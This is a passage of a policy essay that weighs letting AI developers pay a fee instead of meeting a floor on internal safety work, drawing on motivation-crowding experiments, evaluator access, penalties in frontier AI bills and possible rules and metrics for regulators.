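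The lasting effects were largest among pairs who stayed together, who had the most goodwill to lose. When players met a new partner each round, effort under trust contracts was only about 5 in the sessions that later introduced incentives, and the incentives raised it to almost 8. Pairs who stayed together did much better without incentives. Those who used trust contracts throughout averaged an effort of 16.9 in the last third of the experiment, while those who had used fines or bonuses in the middle third averaged 12.6 after returning to trust contracts, about a quarter less. Safety researchers and their managers often work together for years, so they resemble these pairs more than the strangers.

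Fines and bonuses had broadly similar effects, which makes it easier to apply evidence about rewards to a payment option. Past experience also mattered. Among strangers who began with incentives, effort was unrelated to pay when the incentive was too weak to enforce the request, but people who had first worked under trust contracts still worked harder for employers who paid more. An established safety team might therefore withstand a payment option better than one formed after the law took effect.

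The fall in effort came mainly from employers offering lower wages, so a safety team's decline could begin with its managers. A manager who has spent a year comparing the team's work with a fee may give it fewer chips, bring it into discussions later, and question its requests more often. Researchers might respond by doing only what their jobs require. A staff survey could then find that they cared about safety as much as ever, even though they were doing less.

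Workers in the experiment still responded to generous employers, which offers some hope, and some lasting pairs did well under incentives. When employers asked for the maximum effort of 20, far more than any fine or bonus could enforce, workers gave it 72 percent of the time. A fee may therefore do less harm where managers clearly expect more safety work than the fee could secure. However, the participants were students in two-hour sessions, and the incentives applied to workers personally, while a company-level fee would not.

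### What outside research cannot replace

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million grant for outside researchers, argues that companies like OpenAI are uniquely placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a great deal of computing power. It also says that responsible development requires safety work "tightly integrated with model building and deployment." OpenAI has an interest in saying this, since it supports keeping research and resources in-house, but researchers outside the companies describe similar obstacles to doing this work elsewhere.

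*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews the access that developers give to outside organisations that test their models. Most evaluators have black-box access, which means they can question a model and read its answers but cannot examine its internal workings. They often have days rather than weeks to do this. Two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. Evaluators with so little access are more likely to miss a dangerous ability, and those with no access before release can find it only after the public has the model.

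Better access would also bring risks, because an evaluator who can adjust a model or study its safeguards might leak trade secrets or information that would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with tools such as temporary accounts, secure rooms and a dedicated contact person, but these take staff time. Outside research on unreleased models depends on people inside the company who can set up the access, answer questions and explain strange results. A developer that halved its safety team and paid outsiders instead might leave those outsiders with nobody to talk to. The numerical example treats a payment as a substitute for internal research, which is too optimistic for this kind of work because outside and internal research depend on each other.

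More money would not buy access either, as long as developers decide who gets it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says they still do, and lists problems that can spoil an evaluation even when they grant access. Developers may update a model partway through the tests, limit how many questions an evaluator can ask, or switch to a weaker version without warning when their systems are busy. Some evaluators now get much better access. The AI Futures Project mentions that METR has had access at Anthropic similar to an employee's. But a payment to a research fund would not give its grantees the same access.

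Outsiders also cannot stop a launch. A nonprofit can publish a warning, lobby a regulator or speak to a journalist, but it cannot switch off a model at a company and may not know that the model exists. If a developer uses a new model to write code or run experiments before releasing it, only people inside the company can respond in the first hours if it misbehaves. The AI Futures Project would like companies to put a named person in charge of responding to signs of misbehavior, with the power to withdraw the model from internal use.

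A developer also needs staff who can put outside findings to use. If a university team discovers a better way to detect deception, engineers at the developer must read the paper, adapt the method to a much larger model, and persuade their colleagues to accept the delay. A company with few safety researchers will do this slowly, however good the paper is.

### How the money could help

Plenty of useful safety research doesn't need this access. OpenAI says that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage", and recommends independent work on theories and unusual ideas that may not suit any company's plans. Its grant went to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the fund's first grants and put its total funding at £27 million. According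 to OpenAI, the fund's subjects include game theory, cryptography and cognitive science. A mathematician studying whether one AI system can reliably check another, for example, may not need an unreleased model.

Outside researchers can also criticize a company without working for it, though they are less independent if it chooses whom to fund. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes the fellowships, grants and residencies that developers offer as a growing body of outside research tied to the leading companies. The Alignment Project gives donors less influence over grants. OpenAI says that its contribution does not influence which projects the fund selects, so a researcher who embarrasses the company does not need its approval for the next grant.

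A government body may get access that a small nonprofit could not. UK AISI tells job applicants that its staff have priority access to top models. Payments to such an institution could fund some of the work that can't be done through black-box testing, but its staff still could not stop a launch from outside the developer.

The invented developer's $2 billion a year would be roughly 55 times the whole fund of £27 million, which is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. It would pay for about 1,500 projects a year at the fund's maximum grant of £1 million, compared with the 60 in the fund's first round. Large experiments could use much of the money, because computing power is expensive. But good researchers and people able to judge their proposals would remain scarce for years, so much of the early money might go to weak projects or to hiring researchers away from the developers.

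The fee could also strengthen a safety team's case inside the company. Suppose an executive at the invented developer wants to take $100 million of computing power from safety research that counts towards the floor. Before the law, the company would have gained $120 million by using those chips elsewhere. Now it must also pay a $100 million fee, so it gains only $20 million. The head of safety can argue, even to a finance director with no interest in alignment, that $20 million is too little to justify breaking up a team that took years to build.

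Published outside research could also help an employee who objects to a launch. She takes a personal risk when she relies only on her own judgement. If three independent groups have found the same weakness in similar models, she can cite their results, and her managers will find it harder to dismiss her as unusually anxious.

But the fee can also work against the team. At companies where leaders usually accepted the team's objections without asking what they cost, a published price gives leaders a reason to start asking.

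## Rules that could protect internal safety work

A government worried that payment would weaken developers' internal commitment to safety could leave the option to pay out of the law, or allow it under rules that keep enough of the safety work inside the company. Some philosophers would forbid payment even if it did no measurable harm.

### Whether a duty should be for sale

In 1997, as governments negotiated the Kyoto climate treaty, the political philosopher Michael Sandel argued in the *New York Times* that it was immoral to buy the right to pollute. When a community fines a polluter, he wrote, it condemns the pollution, while a fee makes pollution one more business expense. He imagined a rich hiker who drops a beer can into the Grand Canyon and treats the $100 fine as a disposal charge. Even if the money pays for the cleanup, the hiker has still used the canyon as a dump. Sandel also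 feared that letting rich countries buy their way out of cutting emissions would weaken the sense of shared sacrifice that cooperation needs.

Robert Goodin, another political philosopher, had made a related argument in "Selling Environmental Indulgences" (1994). He compared pollution charges with the medieval Church's sale of indulgences, which reduced the punishment for sins. One complaint against the Church was that it had no right to sell forgiveness, and Goodin asked whether governments have any more right to sell permission to damage nature. Letting AI developers pay instead of doing safety work raises the same problem, because an unsafe model would endanger people all over the world, and most of them have no say in what one government accepts on their behalf.

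Economists replied that results matter more than who does the work. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a treaty that lets countries pay for the cheapest cuts achieves larger cuts for the same money. Sandel later accepted, in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), that emitting carbon dioxide is not wrong in itself, since everyone exhales it. He still objected to rich countries paying to avoid changing wasteful habits.

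The economists' reply is weaker for AI because outside research cannot replace all internal work. The dispute is also partly factual, since Sandel's worry about shared sacrifice is a prediction about behaviour, and an economist who cares only about results should count any loss of commitment as a harm. The purely moral question is whether a company that creates a danger has a duty to deal with it itself, even when someone else would do so equally well. Most people would say a parent has such a duty, but it is harder to say this of a company whose staff and shareholders keep changing, and lawmakers can reasonably give more weight to whether the public ends up safer.

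### When a charge and a duty reinforce each other

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, in their survey of 50 experiments, separate two ways in which an incentive can displace a social motive. In categorical crowding out, the mere presence of the incentive does the damage, whatever its size. In marginal crowding out, the damage grows with the incentive. In the compliance model, the moral cost that remains under a fee *p* would be

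*m*₁ = *m*₀ − *a* − *bp*

where *a* is the categorical loss and *b* is the further loss for each unit of the fee. As long as some moral cost remains and *b* is less than 1, the fee improves compliance only if

*p* > *a* / (1 − *b*)

A parent might be willing to give up 40 shekels to avoid the guilt of being late. If charging any fee removes 25 shekels' worth of that guilt, the fee must exceed 25 shekels to make her more punctual. If a fee instead removes 15 shekels' worth at once and another half-shekel's worth for each shekel charged, it must exceed 30. In the Swiss survey on nuclear waste, the loss of motivation seems to have come from offering any payment at all, since the amount made no significant difference. Where most of the loss happens this way, a token fee is the worst choice, because it causes most of the loss and adds little deterrence.

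Incentives and social motives can also strengthen each other. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes contrast the Haifa fine with Ireland's tax of 15 euro cents on plastic shopping bags, introduced in 2002 after a public campaign about litter. Within weeks, shoppers cut their bag use by about 94 percent. The tax was a price in Cooter's sense, since anyone could still buy a bag, yet carrying one became embarrassing. That counts against Sandel's view that a fee removes the stigma. However, switching to a cloth bag costs shoppers almost nothing, so the tax might have reduced bag use this much even without the embarrassment.

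The comparison suggests that before a government introduces a charge, it should explain what the charge is for and involve the people affected, as Asnières did with parents. For a safety floor, those people include the safety researchers who work for developers as well as the developers' lobbyists.

### A fee above the cost of the work

"Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All" (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports two experiments in which small payments led to worse results than no payment. In the first, students took a 50-question IQ test. Those offered nothing extra answered an average of 28.4 questions correctly, compared with 23.1 for those offered NIS 0.10 per correct answer, 34.7 for NIS 1 and 34.1 for NIS 3. Raising the payment from NIS 1 to NIS 3 made no difference. In the second, pairs of students collecting donations raised an average of NIS 239 without a commission, NIS 154 with a 1 percent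 commission and NIS 219 with a 10 percent commission. The higher commission made up most of the drop, but pairs still collected less than they did without one. Both experiments tested rewards, so they support a high fee only by analogy.

The stronger support comes from arithmetic. The table shows the internal share that the hypothetical developer described earlier would choose at different fees, given a floor of 25 percent and projects costing $1.00 to $1.40 per dollar of safety work.

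| Fee per missing dollar | Commitment worth $0.30 | Commitment worth $0.10 | No commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| $1.20 | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| $1.40 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The internal share depends heavily on how much the leaders care when the fee is $1.00, but not at all when it is $1.40. A high fee therefore protects internal work even if it destroys the motivation behind it, but it cannot make the work more conscientious.

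To set the fee, the regulator would need to know what the safety work costs, but the company knows this far better and would gain from understating it. The value of chips also changes quickly, so a fee that was high in January could be low by December. If the fee exceeds every developer's costs, none will choose to pay, and the option will save no money. A fee near the upper end of the range of developers' costs would be a reasonable compromise, because companies would pay only to avoid the projects they were worst at.

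### Work that payment cannot replace

A government could instead limit how much of the floor a developer may pay for. If the floor were 25 percent and companies could pay for at most five percentage points, every developer would have to keep an internal share of at least 20 percent, no matter how low the fee was or how little its managers cared about safety. Carbon markets already use such limits. California let companies use offsets, which are payments for emissions reductions elsewhere, to cover up to 8 percent of their emissions through 2020 and up to 4 percent from 2021 to 2025.

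The main advantage of the limit is that it would work without any change in motivation. Its weakness is that companies may treat the permitted amount as normal. Donors in Senegal cut back towards a threshold, which suggests how this could happen. A limit on quantity also lets the company choose which work to give up, and it would probably choose the work that interfered most with its launches.

A separate internal minimum would deal with that problem by requiring companies to do certain work themselves, such as testing unreleased models, monitoring the models that staff use, and responding when one misbehaves. Companies could then pay towards general research, which outsiders often do as well. The evidence for this division is that outsiders have difficulty getting access. It doesn't come from experiments on motivation.

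Some rules already protect internal work in this way without setting a number. According to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), the European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to give their risk management teams appropriate resources, keep those teams independent, and let staff challenge decisions about risk. The code also says that evaluation teams should have enough staff and computing power, and recommends giving them at least 20 business days with a model before release. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, a duty they could not meet by funding a university (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

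"Appropriate resources" is hard to enforce, though, and a numerical minimum would tempt companies to relabel ordinary engineering as safety work. Minimums also tend to erode when companies can rewrite them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government set minimum standards for each developer's safety framework, review them regularly, and never let them fall below the level of protection already reached. A minimum for internal safety work that couldn't be lowered would survive a change of leadership better than OpenAI's promise of compute did.

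### Treating a shortfall as a violation

The law could also call a shortfall a breach and punish it, so that payment would never count as compliance. The studies of wording by Kurz and others give some support for this, as does an experiment by Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova, who told players in a group game that they were expected to contribute a minimum amount. This statement had more effect when combined with a weak financial incentive than on its own. The incentive seems to have strengthened the obligation instead of replacing it.

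A safety regulator would have to take further action against developers that paid year after year. Otherwise, developers could treat the payment as a price, as German employers could with the levy.

It would also matter who received the money. Results from Kornhauser and colleagues suggest that a government should send a fine to the treasury if it wants the fine to feel like punishment, but then the money would not fund safety research. That would be a bad trade-off if many developers fell short for reasons they could not control.

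Treating every shortfall as a violation removes most of the flexibility that justified a payment option. A company that could not find enough researchers would be breaking the law even if it paid others to do the work. A regulator could restore some flexibility by granting exemptions in advance, for a fixed period and for stated reasons. This resembles American wetland rules, which require builders to show they have avoided and reduced damage as far as practicable before they may compensate for the rest.

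### Penalties in current AI laws and bills

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failures such as not reporting an incident or not following the company's own published framework. Its stricter duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* puts the penalty caps in the three states' laws between $1 million and $3 million.

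Federal bills go further. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Wilful defiance would also be a crime. A 2025 Senate bill set a minimum penalty of $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged this enough to hurt even the largest companies and deter them from treating fines as a cost of doing business. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on LessWrong, is more doubtful, noting that $1 million a day "may not sting" a company earning $30 billion a year. The following comparison uses that revenue as an illustration.

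| Rule | Maximum for one violation | Share of $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.003% |
| FRONTIER Act (July), ordinary duties, for a year | $365 million | 1.2% |
| FRONTIER Act (July), defying a 90-day emergency order | $900 million | 3% |
| EU AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover | $900 million | 3% |

None of these penalties applies to a safety floor, and deterrence depends more on the cost of obeying than on the company's revenue. Filing an incident report costs very little, so a fine of $1 million a day could easily be enough to secure one. A floor would cost the hypothetical developer much more. If its leaders' commitment had fallen to $0.10 per dollar, doing the missing 20 points of safety work would cost it a net $2.2 billion a year. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, about a sixth of that, so the company would save money by breaking the law.

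Whether a fine of $1 million a day would deter a purely selfish company could depend on how the law counted violations. If each missing percentage point were a separate violation, the fine would be $365 million a year per point, while the work would cost about $110 million, so the fine would deter the company. A legislature that copied the headline figure from an existing bill without specifying how to count violations could create a penalty that companies treat as a low price for skipping the work.

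Two bills from late 2026 rely less on fines. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises that the SAFE AI Act will combine civil penalties with emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but gives no penalty amounts (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the act's draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. A government centre could also limit the inputs that companies use to develop frontier models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. Senate leaders have discussed a similar power to block unsafe models, along with a duty to design products to prevent catastrophe (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

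A company that needs a regulator's approval before a launch cannot launch just by paying. If the regulator asked for evidence that only a capable internal team could produce, that team would gain bargaining power even if the rules set no minimum budget for it. But the regulator might accept weak evidence, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### Repeat payments, publicity and payment in kind

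Rising fees would let a developer pay cheaply once but not indefinitely. Suppose the fee for each dollar a developer falls short is $1.00 in the first year, $1.25 in the second and $1.50 in the third. A company that would spend a net $1.10 to do the same work internally would pay in the first year and do the work from the second. This suits a spending floor that rises faster than companies can hire. Managers would also know that paying has further consequences, which parents in Haifa had no reason to expect. New York's RAISE Act uses a simple version, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

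The fine in Asnières is only weak evidence for escalation, because so much else changed there at the same time. A year of cheap payment could also do lasting harm if the safety team broke up that year. And the rule penalises a company that will always be worse at safety research than the nonprofit it pays, even though payment makes most sense for such a company.

The government could preserve more flexibility by publishing each developer's internal share and payments, and by requiring the developer's board to approve any payment after hearing from the head of safety. Customers and recruits could then see more easily who did the work, and a finance director would find it harder to decide alone to pay. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a redacted audit report every year. ARI proposes that each developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework and publish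 summaries of how far it has automated its safety, evaluation and oversight work.

Laboratory evidence for making payments public is encouraging. In one experiment, a fine improved punctuality only when it was both public and punitive. But disclosure could backfire if it revealed that all developers pay. Requiring board approval could also make payment seem more respectable, since a manager could tell an unhappy engineer that the directors had considered the decision and agreed. That justification would be harder to use if the board had to publish its reasons and any objection from the head of safety.

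Payment in computing power, as in the AI Futures donation route, would leave a company less to gain from cutting safety work, but it is uncertain whether it would feel less like a purchase. In "Effort for Payment" (2004), the psychologists James Heyman and Dan Ariely found that people worked less hard for a small sum of money than for nothing, but a small gift of sweets did not reduce their effort. When the researchers mentioned what the sweets cost, people behaved as they had for cash. Computing power has a well-known hourly price, so a finance director would immediately convert it into money. The charity option in the Gothenburg blood study offers little more guidance, since it did not replace giving blood.

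A developer could also lend researchers to a nonprofit or a government institute. The researchers might return with new methods and useful contacts, but while they were away the company would lack the people most likely to object to a bad decision. Lending staff should therefore count only towards work above the internal minimum.

Some of these rules would keep more of the original saving than others. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which two developers each owed 100 units of safety research and the second developer's cost was $3 million a unit, twice the nonprofit's.

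| Rule | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No payment option | $400 million |
| Unlimited payment at the nonprofit's cost | $250 million |
| Fee above $3 million per unit | $400 million |
| At most half of the floor payable | $325 million |
| 20 units must be internal, the rest payable | $280 million |
| Rising charges, passing $3 million in the third year | $250 million at first, $400 million from the third year |
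| Publication and board approval | $250 million plus administration |

Payment in computing power would preserve the saving if the second developer's costs were high because it lacked researchers, since the nonprofit could supply them. It would save nothing if those costs were high because the developer's chips were unusually valuable. On these figures, a small internal minimum is the best value, because it costs $30 million more than unlimited payment and protects the work that outsiders are least able to do. Combined with publication and a fee near the upper end of companies' costs, it would leave developers some choice without making it cheap to neglect safety work.

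### What a regulator could measure

Since nobody knows how strongly developers would react, a government should collect figures on their safety work both before and after it offers a payment option. The four-week baseline used in Haifa would be far too short for companies whose spending changes with every large training run. A year would be better, and it should begin before companies know the terms, because they could otherwise adjust their figures in advance.

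The most obvious thing to measure is the share of a company's resources that goes to its own safety work. Regulators should record computing power and staff separately, since a company could keep the same computing power on safety work while losing the people who direct it. They should also define safety work in advance, so that companies can't appear to make progress by relabelling other work. The AI Futures Project suggests several ways to check how companies divide their computing power, including auditors who work inside the company, interviews with whistleblowers, and devices that monitor traffic in data centres.

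A regulator could use staff turnover to detect damage that doesn't show up in spending figures. It should compare safety researchers with other researchers at the same company, because a booming job market would affect both. Turnover on small teams varies a lot by chance. If a team of 50 normally loses 15 percent of its members a year, or seven or eight people, ten or more would leave by chance in about one year in five. The regulator should therefore ask why people left and where they went, and combine data from several years or companies before drawing conclusions.

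Launch delays come closest to measuring a safety team's power, but more delays might mean either that a company had become more careful or that its models had become more dangerous. A better record would list each formal objection from safety staff, who decided on it, and whether the company delayed, changed or cancelled the launch. The regulator could then track the share of serious objections that changed a decision. Companies would be tempted to leave awkward objections unrecorded, so the regulator would need ARI's rule against penalising a developer solely for a truthful disclosure.

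Anonymous surveys could show whether staff still enforce norms among themselves. Questions about recent events would be more reliable than questions about feelings, given how poorly people seem to predict the effects of a fine. A survey might ask whether an employee had seen someone skip a safety test in the past three months, whether she had objected, and what happened next. An outside body should run it and withhold results for very small groups, such as a team of six, because readers could work out who gave which answer. Following the same employees from year to year would separate changes in their attitudes from the effect of rapid hiring. SB 53 already requires large developers to give staff involved in risk management an anonymous way to report dangers internally, but the number of reports is hard to interpret because it can rise when problems increase or when people trust the system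 more.

Before-and-after figures would still mix the effect of payment with everything else that happened in the same year. A pilot could help by imposing the same floor on every participant and giving only some of them the option to pay. But with six developers, there are 20 ways to choose the three that receive the option, so chance alone would put the three largest falls in internal share at those three companies one time in 20. Switching the option on and off at different companies in different years would provide more comparisons, but it could also cause the lasting damage the regulator was trying to detect.
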